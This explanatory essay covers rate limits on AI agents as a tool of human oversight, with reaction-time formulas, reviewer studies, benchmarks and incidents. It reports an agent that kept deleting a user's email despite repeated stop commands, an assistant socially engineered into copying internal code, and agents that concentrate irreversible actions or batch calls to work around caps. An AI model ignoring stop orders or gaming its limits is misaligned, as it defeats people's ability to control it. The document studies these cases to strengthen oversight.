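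An agent can cause a serious breach while spending very little. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which Mandiant's testers persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorized security exercise. They gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, which the company had approved, and the assistant copied sensitive internal code there. Copying code takes only a few commands, so a budget large enough for the assistant's ordinary work would almost certainly have allowed it.

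The accounting agent did both kinds of damage. A $50 budget would have prevented nearly all of the $50,000 bill, but the agent could still have made about 15 calls before reaching that limit, and any of them might have written to the live billing databases. To protect the transactions, the company would have had to limit those writes directly, or have the agent only propose corrections for someone else to apply.

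## Setting the cap so that a person has time to step in

Deleting a message costs almost nothing, so the mailbox's owner needs a cap on deletions as well as a budget. The right cap depends mainly on how long a person takes to stop the agent.

### From reaction time to a number

Let T₁ be the time from the agent's first mistake until somebody notices, T₂ the time that person takes to decide what to do, and T₃ the time until the agent actually stops. A token bucket allows at most b + rt actions in any period t, so the agent's exposure is at most

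b + r(T₁ + T₂ + T₃).

Suppose the cap lets the agent delete 20 messages at once and then six a minute, and it starts deleting the wrong ones. The owner notices after five minutes, then takes four more to work out what is happening and another two to reach the computer and stop the agent. In those 11 minutes the agent can delete at most 20 + 6 × 11 = 86 messages. An uncapped agent working at 120 a minute would delete 1,320.

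To choose a cap, the owner first decides how many wrong deletions would be tolerable, N, and solves for the rate:

r = (N − b) / (T₁ + T₂ + T₃).

If the owner can tolerate 50 actions, the rate can be at most 30/11, or about 2.7 actions a minute. Cutting the burst from 20 to 5 raises that limit to about 4.1. If the burst is larger than the number of actions the owner can tolerate, no rate is low enough.

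The cap should allow for long response times, not just typical ones. An owner who usually notices within five minutes but sleeps for eight hours could wake up to 20 + 6 × 480 = 2,900 deletions. Keeping the total to 50 by lowering the rate alone would limit the agent to one deletion every 16 minutes. It works better to give the agent a budget of 50 deletions that refills only when the owner has looked at the log, so that the owner loses at most 50 messages however long they sleep.

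Shortening the time a person needs to step in is often better than lowering the rate. If an alert and a stop button on the owner's phone cut that time from 11 minutes to two, the agent can make 33 deletions a minute with the same exposure of 86 deletions.

### Reviewing every action takes a much lower cap

A cap of six deletions a minute gives the owner time to notice that something is going wrong, but not to check every deletion. If checking a deletion takes 30 seconds, one person can check 120 an hour, but the agent can make 360.

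Setting the cap at 120 an hour seems to solve this, but an agent that keeps working at that rate will still build up a backlog. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing expert review of AI output, describes the backlog Q with the rule

Q(next) = max(0, Q + A − K),

where A is the review work that arrives in a period and K is the reviewers' capacity. The zero is what causes the trouble. In an hour that brings 100 requests, the reviewer has ten idle minutes and can't spend them on requests that haven't arrived. An hour that brings 140 leaves 20 waiting. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the average backlog keeps growing even though the work matches the capacity on average. It grows slowly at first. Under the usual textbook assumptions, a reviewer who starts the day with an empty queue has about 35 requests waiting after eight hours, or 17 minutes of work.

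Below full capacity the backlog settles down. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people who check AI output. The average wait before a review begins is

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × the average review time,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use and c measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their average). The table assumes 30-second reviews and c = 1.

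| Requests an hour | Capacity in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 1 hour |
| 120 | 100% | Grows without limit |

These are long-run averages, and a queue near full capacity takes many hours to reach them. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would halve. A few very long reviews would make them longer.

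A single agent that waits for each approval before doing anything else can't build a backlog, because the reviewer sets its pace. Backlogs come from scripts, sub-agents and several agents that share a reviewer. A backlog delays the work if actions need approval first, and adds to T₁ if the reviewer checks them afterwards. In the second case, a reviewer who is 17 minutes behind an agent taking two actions a minute will find a mistake about 34 actions late.

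Overload can also make the reviews worse. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer facing a long queue does best by checking only the riskier items and letting more of the others through unread. This result describes a rational reviewer and was not observed in real ones, but it suggests leaving some slack. If simple division gives 120 reviews an hour, a person who reviews for 45 minutes of each hour can do 90, and 80 percent of that is 72.

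### How well people catch a bad action

Even the figure of 72 an hour holds only if the reviewer pays attention to each request. The best direct evidence on whether reviewers do comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code, which asked for permission as it went. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

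Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. But the pattern is similar in ordinary use, where users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that people examine one substantial proposal more closely than a stream of small ones.

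These results show a weakness in the exposure formula, which treats T₁ as a fixed amount of time. Suppose instead that a person looks at every action and has a chance p of recognizing each bad one. On average, the agent then completes 1/p bad actions by the time the person recognizes one, which is about 7 if p is 13.6 percent and 20 if p is 5 percent. This number does not depend on the rate r. Halving the agent's speed doubles the time until someone notices but leaves the number of bad actions the same, so the cap limits only what the agent does during T₂ and T₃.

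A slower rate does reduce the damage done before anyone notices if the time it takes to notice doesn't depend on the agent's speed, for example when a customer complains, an hourly report arrives or the owner comes back from lunch. It may also help if people use the extra time to look more carefully. Nobody seems to have tested that. Anthropic's experiment varied the number of earlier requests, not their pace.

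Other studies suggest that having more time won't by itself make people review actions carefully. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved some type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were no more careful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of requests a session. In 31, the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

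People who let an agent run may still be supervising it. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and the most experienced in over 40 percent, but the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, about 9 percent of the time against 5 percent. They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, and an exposure cap suits that style of supervision better than a review cap does. According to the same summary, the median stretch of work lasted 45 seconds, which a person may watch in full, but the longest lasted over 45 minutes, which is probably too long to watch.

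In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and that long use of automation wears down the attention and expertise that supervision needs. It is a position paper based on other people's research, much of it on earlier kinds of automation. The remedies it proposes include reviewing a finished batch instead of single steps, enforcing breaks, and planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. Planted errors are especially useful for setting a cap because they let the operator measure p.

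### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) explains that Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

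In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, which is about $10 million a minute or $115 a trade.

If a limiter had allowed the router a burst of 1,000 orders and then 1,000 a minute, the router could have sent 46,000 orders in 45 minutes. If each order led to one trade and each trade lost the same $115, the loss would have been about $5.3 million, or just over 1 percent of the actual loss.

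That estimate assumes Knight's staff would have taken the same 45 minutes. Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, and with a hundredth of the volume they might have taken much longer to notice a problem. Over a full trading day of six and a half hours, the capped router could have sent 391,000 orders and lost $45 million. But the real trades were numerous enough to move prices, so each trade would probably have lost less if there had been fewer of them.

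The cap might also have interfered with Knight's business, since the router handled about 1 percent of all trading in listed US shares. A limit of 100 smaller orders for each customer order would have suited the fault better, because the faulty server's orders led to an average of nearly 19,000 trades for each customer order. With that limit, the 212 customer orders could have produced at most 21,200 smaller orders and, on the same assumptions, a loss of about $2.4 million, however long the staff took to step in.

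Knight's staff had information about the error but could not use it quickly. Before the market opened, the company's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The main monitoring screen did not show each account's limit or raise an alarm when trading passed it. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit. At its average pace, the router would have reached that limit in under a second, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders.

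T₂ and T₃ therefore seem to have taken up most of the 45 minutes. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An operator can remove most of the decision-making from T₂ by writing such a rule in advance, for example "if the account passes its limit, disconnect first and investigate afterwards".

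### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had deleted her email while she was telling it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. This account comes from her own posts and screenshots.

Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier conversation to make room for more. Compaction removed her instruction. The screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing, telling it to stop at 6:01 and 6:02, and writing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it carried on. She ran to the computer,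 and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she could stop it only by killing all its processes.

TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Nobody has published exactly how long the deletions took, but if they took five minutes, the agent deleted about 40 a minute. The cap from the start of this section, which allows a burst of 20 and then six a minute, would have limited it to 20 + 6 × 5 = 50 deletions in that time.

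This result assumes that the limiter counted messages. The agent's commands looped through the inbox, so a cap on tool calls might have had no effect. The result also assumes that the limiter ran outside the model. Compaction removed the request to wait, and it could also have removed a cap written in the instructions.

Yue noticed the problem and decided to act within a few minutes, but she had trouble stopping the agent. If she had been an hour from home with no other way to reach the computer, the agent could have deleted 380 messages under the cap, more than it reportedly deleted without one. A control on her phone that cut off the agent's access to the mail account would have helped more than a lower rate.

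### What slowing an agent costs

The most obvious drawback of a low cap is delay. An agent with 1,000 messages to delete finishes in under nine minutes at 120 a minute, but takes about two hours and 45 minutes if it can delete 20 in an initial burst and then six a minute. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automatic check produced about 25 percent more pull requests than those who did not. Some of the difference may come from the kind of teams that chose to adopt it, but it gives a rough idea of how much frequent interruptions reduce output.

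*Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, proposes a "leash", which is stricter than a cap. An AI system would have to get a person's approval before any consequential action and make sure that the person understands the reasons, by quizzing them if necessary. The speaker concedes that there would be great pressure to abandon the leash because it slows things down, and that it could remove many of the benefits of AI.

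That pressure is a safety problem as well as an economic one. The users who turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of requests ended up with less protection than a lighter control would have given them. A very low cap encourages the same response from anyone with permission to raise it.

Slowness can also cause harm directly when an attacker is fast. If an intruder takes over ten computers a minute and the defending agent may disconnect only six, the defender falls behind by four more computers every minute. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that new AI models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 percent, and it calls for research on patching faster. A general rule that agents should work at human speed would hinder faster patching.

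These objections are strong against a single cap on everything an agent does, but weaker against a cap on write actions only, which lets the mailbox agent read at full speed and slows only its deletions. Claude Code's automatic check makes a similar division, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It skips file reads, and it also skips edits inside the project because a person can review those later through version control. It covers shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

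The same reasoning helps in cyber defence. Disconnecting a computer is usually easy to reverse, so an operator could set a high cap on disconnections that would still catch a runaway agent. The operator could then allow the agent to erase computers only slowly or with approval. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because disconnecting a hospital's servers can do serious harm in minutes. In that case the operator has to compare the damage from a mistaken agent with the damage from a slow one, and may reasonably choose the faster agent.

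An automatic check can also detect some faults in place of a person. Claude Code's check stops the agent and calls for a person after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If a check detects faults within seconds, the operator can allow a much higher rate. But Anthropic found that an earlier version of Claude Code's check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The cap should therefore be low enough that, when the check misses a fault, the operator could tolerate what the agent does before a person notices.

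### When a cap keeps a person in control

A cap preserves oversight only if someone is alerted, can understand what the agent is doing, can stop it, and can tolerate or undo what it has done by then. An operator can test each of these conditions before relying on the cap.

For the alert, the operator can plant a harmless fault unannounced and measure how long someone takes to respond. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known errors into the stream of approvals while reviewers carry their normal workload, since people who catch an error in a quiet test may miss it on a busy day. The operator should use the slowest responses for T₁.

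A request that reads "Delete 340 messages from 12 senders, recoverable for 30 days" lets a person understand the action and decide quickly, while the equivalent line of code does not. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can recover from the action.

The person needs to practise stopping the agent in the middle of a long command, from wherever they are likely to be. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) classified public reports of AI incidents and found that someone or something stopped the system in only 31.7 percent of the 120 that involved autonomous agents, though it cautions that its labels for autonomy are among its least reliable. People also hesitate to press a button when they will lose hours of work. *Intervenability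 as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) therefore proposes a temporary interruption that is easy to reverse. A pause that saves the agent's progress should shorten T₂, because the person can stop the agent when they suspect a problem and investigate afterwards.

The last test is to undo as many actions as the agent could take before someone steps in. With the cap of six a minute, the tester restores 86 deleted messages and times how long it takes. If they can be restored from the trash, losing 86 is a nuisance and the owner could raise the cap, but if the agent deletes permanently, even 86 may be too many. For an email that the agent must never send, N is zero, so no positive rate satisfies the formula. The agent then needs approval for that action or must be blocked from taking it.

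## Testing how capped agents and trading programs change their behaviour

The exposure formula counts actions and treats them all as equally harmful. That is reasonable for a cap on deletions, because one deletion is much like another. But when a cap covers many kinds of action, the harm also depends on which ones the agent chooses.

### What a cap removes when the agent keeps its best actions

Suppose an agent could usefully take 100 actions in an hour. Five are worth 100 points each to its task, 15 are worth 10 each and 80 are worth 1 each, for a total of 730. With a cap of 20 actions, an agent that can rank them takes the top 20 and keeps 650 points. The cap removes 80 percent of the actions but only 11 percent of the value. If all 100 actions were worth the same, the cap would also remove 80 percent of the value.

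The table compares an agent that ranks its actions perfectly with one that picks them at random.

| Cap | Effect kept with perfect ranking | Effect kept on average with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 actions | 93% | 50% |
| 20 actions | 89% | 20% |
| 10 actions | 75% | 10% |
| 5 actions | 68% | 5% |

The middle column assumes that the agent can tell in advance which actions are worth most, and that it knows about the cap early enough to plan for it. An agent that doesn't know about the cap may spend its 20 actions on whatever comes first, which puts it closer to the right-hand column.

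The third assumption is that the actions are independent, and dropping it changes the result greatly. Suppose each of the five best actions works only after nine of the small ones, as when an agent has to read nine messages to find the one with a password. Each valuable action then takes ten actions in total. A cap of 20 allows two of these sequences, worth 2 × (100 + 9) = 218 points, so it removes 70 percent of the effect.

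The points also measure how useful an action is to the task, not how harmful it is. The cap still allows a harmful action that ranks high for the task, as permanent deletion does for an agent told to empty a mailbox. Precautions such as making a backup tend to rank low, so a cap may remove them first.

Most experiments on language-model agents limit the total number of actions, not the rate. A rate cap also limits the total over any fixed period, such as the 11 minutes the mailbox's owner needs to step in. But an agent with a rate cap can wait and continue later, while one with a fixed budget has to leave some work undone, so these experiments probably overstate how much a rate cap would change an agent's choices.

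### Agents with a fifth of their usual actions

In *R³-Bench*, the closest test of the arithmetic, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of six problems, with one allowance of actions for each set. They measured how many actions each model used without a limit, then set the allowance at either 80 or 20 percent of that number. The agent could see how many actions it had left.

The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six with 80 percent of the usual actions and with 20 percent. The tighter limit allows three quarters fewer actions than the looser one. If every action contributed equally, the number of correct answers would also fall by three quarters.

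| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Abstract reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.85 → 4.46 | 4.52 → 2.24 | 5.12 → 3.77 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.40 → 3.64 | 4.80 → 1.92 | 4.72 → 1.80 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.96 → 4.64 | 4.72 → 2.78 | 4.80 → 4.62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.48 → 4.48 | 4.10 → 2.60 | 4.12 → 4.36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4.16 → 4.48 | 4.06 → 2.02 | 4.06 → 3.78 |
| Hy-3 | 1.56 → 1.80 | 1.38 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.22 |

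The largest drop among the 18 scores was 62 percent, for GPT-5.5 in abstract reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.8's mathematics score fell by only 8 percent. A few scores rose, possibly by chance, since each is an average over only 50 sets.

Performance fell most in programming, probably because an agent has to run code to find out whether it works. In mathematics, a model can do much of the work by reasoning, which did not count as an action. The limit also exempted routine file operations. Some of the agents' resilience may therefore come from shifting work into uncounted steps rather than from choosing counted actions better.

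The agents were far from perfect at choosing which problems to spend their actions on. Wang and colleagues also ran every problem separately and used the results to calculate the best possible division of each allowance. With the tighter limit, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the best division in mathematics, but in programming it solved 2.24 problems when the best division would have solved 3.56. In 59 percent of the cases where it missed a problem included in the best division, it had spent the actions on other problems. GPT-5.5 never made a substantive change of strategy partway through a set, even after seeing how its first attempts had gone.

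A simple rule in the agent's software recovered part of the loss. Wang and colleagues required three of the models to try every problem once before using a second action on any of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, matching its score with four times the allowance. GLM-5.2 also improved in programming but got worse in mathematics. An operator who finds that a model wastes its allowance therefore can't assume it will still do so after someone improves the software around it.

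### Where the ranking fails

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, state that an agent limited to K tool calls does best by making the K calls with the largest gains. To test how closely models follow this rule, they asked each model 500 questions about people, places and other subjects, with and without a web search. The difference between a model's two scores on a question measures how much the search helped.

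They then counted only the first 100 searches that each model chose to make. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.60 without searching and 0.80 when it searched every time, so 100 searches on randomly chosen questions should give about 0.64. Gemma's own choices gave 0.63. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68, compared with the 0.64 expected from random choice. Gemma's poor result is partly due to the design, because it searched on 92 percent of the questions and so used its first 100 searches on roughly the first 100 questions.

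In another version, the prompt stated the price of a search and the number of searches left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still went over their budgets. Wu and colleagues ran these budget tests on six open models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind current ones. They left out GPT-5.5, the newest model in their study.

Newer models also allocate badly in some settings. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents a stream of 60 tasks of eight types. The agent could build at most three tools, and each tool handled every later task of its type. Three types were common and five were rare, but the agent had to discover which were which. A good policy is to wait until a type appears a second time before building a tool for it. This policy earns 43.0 points on average, compared with 34.6 for building a tool the first time a type appears.

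Wang and Xu presented the same choice in several forms. The most abstract had the agent draw colored balls and decide which three colors to keep, while the most concrete had it write working scripts for numerical problems. The table shows how often each model used part of its allowance on a type it had not seen before.

| Model | Colored balls | Writing scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 100% |
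| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote "Still gathering information; too early to commit a keep" when working with the balls, but with the scripts it began building on the first problem. The two GPT models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have hurt their results, and newer models have since replaced all four. But each model behaved so differently on the two tasks that an abstract test of budgeting can't predict how an agent will budget while it works.

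An agent that uses its allowance on whatever comes first is easier to restrain, because capping its actions reduces its effects roughly in proportion. But it is risky to count on an agent behaving this way. Wang and Xu suggest having one agent decide what to build and another build it, which would bring the better judgment from the abstract version into real work.

### What changes when the agent knows about the cap

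Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro difficult research questions and different limits on web searches. Lowering the limit from 100 to 30 only reduced the average number of searches per question from 14.24 to 13.77. A limit of 10 cut the average to 7.87 and the share of correct answers from 12.6 to 10.3 percent.

The researchers then added a short message after each search showing how many searches the agent had used and how many remained. Still limited to 10 searches, the agent made 8.48 on average and opened nearly twice as many web pages. Its share of correct answers rose to 12.8 percent, recovering all the accuracy it had lost to the limit. The loss and the recovery were each about twice the variation between runs (1.2 points either way at the limit of 100). The message also helped two other models and improved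 results on two other sets of questions. With the message, accuracy kept rising at larger limits, where it had leveled off without the message.

An agent that knows its cap can finish in good order instead of stopping halfway through a pair of steps, but it can also plan around the cap, which makes oversight harder. Keeping the cap secret does little to prevent this, because the first refused action reveals it.

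A call limit can wipe out most of an agent's successes if the agent doesn't know about it. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on long office tasks whose reference solutions average about 112 tool calls. Without a limit, agents succeeded in 43.3 percent of runs. The researchers then applied limits to the same finished runs, when the agents could no longer adapt, and counted only the successes that fitted within them. With a limit of twice the number of calls in the reference solution, 26.7 percent of runs succeeded, and at 1.2 times, 0.7 percent did.

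The same benchmark suggests which actions an informed agent might give up. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191 calls, 71 percent more than the reference solutions. It made nearly twice as many database queries and almost four times as many document searches, but slightly fewer calls that carry out business operations (26.9 against 28.7). It could drop 79 lookups, or 41 percent of all its calls, and still carry out every operation. If it met a cap on total calls this way, the cap would reduce its reading without changing its effect on the business. Some of those lookups are repeats, but others help the agent avoid mistakes.

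Training can make agents adapt more thoroughly. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. Each task came with a limit, and training penalized the model for exceeding it. Some of the limits applied to steps. A step is one reply from the model, which can contain several calls to the apps. The larger model made about 1.5 to 1.6 calls per step with a limit of 32 steps, and about 1.9 with a limit of 10. An otherwise similar model, trained only to complete tasks, made about one call per step whatever the limit.

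At 1.9 calls per step, a limit of ten steps allows 19 calls, nearly double what an operator might expect. The agent wasn't breaking a rule, and its instructions had recommended combining calls. Still, in this experiment the agent responded to a tighter limit by making more calls in each step. The learned behavior carried over to limits that the models had not seen in training and to a different set of tasks.

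A developer can also build the ranking into the software around the model. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, describe a controller for agents that answer research questions. It keeps several lines of inquiry open, asks the model to score each one, and chooses the next with a probability proportional to

V^(1/r),

where V is the score and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. With a full budget, a line that scores 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.4. When a quarter of the budget remains, the exponent is 4 and the better line is 16 times as likely. The controller thus explores widely at first and concentrates on its best option as the budget runs out. Li and colleagues report that it did better on a small budget than a standard method did with four times as much.

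Without such help, agents often misjudge how much more they will need to spend. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict this partway through a task. The predictions were consistently too optimistic, and the agents kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to finish. Stronger agents predicted only somewhat better than weaker ones. Training improved the predictions, so this weakness may not last.

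### How few actions the best models now need

A cap restrains an agent only if the agent would otherwise exceed it. *CLASHarness* (2026) ran several models on the same computer tasks with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps. Claude Opus 5 reached the 20-step limit in 0.5 percent of rounds, and doubling the limit raised its success rate by less than two percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a weaker model, reached the 20-step limit in 89.2 percent of rounds, often because it was rereading files or repeating commands.

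The best evidence on how efficiently current models act comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be new to every player. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to work them out by acting, which makes each action valuable as a source of information. The score for a completed level is

min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number taken by a roughly median person among those who completed the level. A system that uses twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1 percent. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), prints the formula with the limit of 1.15 inside the square. The version above is the official scoring program's, as given in *VISTA* (2026), and it agrees with the paper's own statement that a level can earn at most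 115 percent.

The rule counts only moves in the game as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. It also limits the total score for each game to 100 percent, so a system that needs far fewer actions than the human baseline can get the same perfect score as one that only matches it.

In March 2026 the best models scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On average, it used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level. By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent. Many smaller models released that autumn scored below 10 percent.

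If a model needs about half as many actions as a person, a cap set at a person's pace lets it accomplish about twice as much in the same time. How far this carries over to office work is uncertain, because the games have fixed rules and few controls, and an agent handling email can't substitute reasoning for reading a message. But the number of actions models need has changed quickly, so a cap set by testing one model may not suit the next.

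Efficiency also depends on the software around the model. The figures for GPT-6 Astra's actions come from a setup that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. Its best score was 99.9 percent in that setup and 62.7 percent in the standard one, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write. Giving an agent better memory may therefore let it accomplish more under the same cap.

### When many programs respond to the same limit

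Most of these experiments tested one agent at a time. When many agents face the same limit, they can respond in the same way at once. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs a round and the smaller one could process two. In one test, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, all 16 agents chose the larger server. The ten it refused could see that the smaller server had been idle, and all ten moved there. The eight refused there all moved back. When the agents could not see how many requests each server had received, most of the refused agents tried the larger server again, and the group finished sooner.

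Stock exchanges have a lot of experience with this problem because trading programs send enormous numbers of messages, mostly offers to buy or sell that they change or cancel within moments. In 2012, several exchanges and regulators began charging for excess messages. A charge is less strict than a cap because traders can pay to keep sending messages, but it gives them a reason to decide which ones to drop. Later studies measured what the programs did and what happened to everyone else in the market.

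In April 2012, Canada's regulator began charging trading firms according to their share of all messages. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that messages fell by about 30 percent. The spread between the best buying and selling prices widened by about 9 percent, which made trading more expensive. Many of the lost messages had come from firms that continually offer to both buy and sell. These firms update their offers whenever the market moves so that nobody can trade with them at an outdated price. If updates cost more, the firms can protect themselves by making less generous offers.

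Oslo's exchange designed its charge more narrowly. From September 2012, a firm that placed more than 70 orders for every trade it completed in a month paid 0.05 kroner for each order above that limit. The exchange did not count orders that stood unchanged for more than a second or changes that improved an offer. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that the ratio of orders to trades fell, while spreads, the volume on offer and price volatility stayed much the same.

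Under the Oslo rule, a hypothetical firm that sends 10,000 counted orders and completes 100 trades in a month is 3,000 orders over its allowance and owes 150 kroner. It can avoid the charge by sending 3,000 fewer orders. It can also avoid it without reducing its activity, either by completing 43 more trades or by leaving 3,000 of its orders in place for just over a second. A fall in the measured ratio therefore doesn't prove that the programs became less active, just as a fall in tool calls doesn't prove that an agent is changing fewer files.

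The difference between Canada and Oslo suggests that exempting useful messages protects the market, and Jørgensen and colleagues favor that explanation. They also note that trading conditions worsened in Italy, which introduced a charge in the same year. But evidence from India suggests the opposite. *When is the order-to-trade ratio fee effective?*, by Aggarwal, Panchapagesan and Thomas, compares two such charges on the country's main exchange. The first applied to all orders and was meant to protect the exchange's limited computing capacity. The ratio of orders to trades fell and trading became easier. The second was meant to slow down fast traders and exempted some orders, and it had little effect on the ratio or on how easy it was to trade.

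The four cases involved different markets and different charges, so they can't show whether exemptions are a good idea. They do show that the number of messages and the quality of the market can change independently. In Canada, firms dropped the messages that were no longer worth the charge, and other traders bore part of the cost. An agent under a cap might likewise drop the checks that matter more to the mailbox's owner than to the task.

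### A test to run before relying on a cap

An operator can test how a particular agent responds to a cap by running it on copies of real work, such as a duplicate mailbox that can be restored after each run.

1. Measure how fast the agent works without a cap, then set caps at about 80, 50, 20 and 5 percent of that rate. A cap the agent never reaches gives no information. In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026), for example, accuracy rose as the limit went from 10 to 30 tool calls and then leveled off, because few questions needed more.
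2. Run each cap with the agent informed of it and again with the agent uninformed. For the uninformed runs, hold excess actions in a queue, since a refusal would give the cap away.
3. Stop some runs after the time a supervisor needs to step in, and let others finish. The first group shows what the agent can do before anyone intervenes, and the second shows whether the cap damages the work.
4. For each action, record the time, whether anyone could undo it, and how many messages or files it affected. Record the agent's reading and checking as well.
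5. If the agent will share its allowance with sub-agents or other agents, repeat the test with all of them running.

The next table shows how two agents might respond to a cap of two actions a minute. Each would take ten a minute without the cap. The figures are invented, and all except those in the last row cover the first ten minutes.

| | No cap | Cap only slows the agent | Cap makes the agent concentrate |
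|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Permanent deletions (calls) | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Share of actions that are irreversible | 10% | 10% | 45% |
| Messages permanently deleted | 10 | 2 | 90 |
| Deleted messages that the agent read first | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| First permanent deletion | Minute 1 | Minute 5 | Minute 1 |
| Jobs eventually completed correctly | 95% | 95% | 95% |

In the middle column, the agent takes the same actions in the same order, but five times more slowly. The cap works as intended, and a supervisor who needs ten minutes to respond finds two messages deleted. In the right-hand column, the agent starts deleting immediately, handles ten messages per call and skips most of the reading. The supervisor finds 90 messages deleted, nine times as many as without a cap. Task success is the same in both columns, so an operator who measured only that would miss the difference.

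The share of irreversible actions can also mislead if an operator looks at it alone. An agent that merely stops rereading the same messages will have a higher share without doing any more damage. A better measure divides the change in irreversible effects by the change in actions:

(irreversible effects with the cap ÷ without it) / (actions with the cap ÷ without it).

A result of 1 means the cap reduces actions and irreversible effects in the same proportion. If the cap cuts actions to a fifth, a result of 5 means it has left irreversible effects unchanged, and a higher result means it has increased them. The result for the right-hand column is (90/10) / (20/100) = 45.

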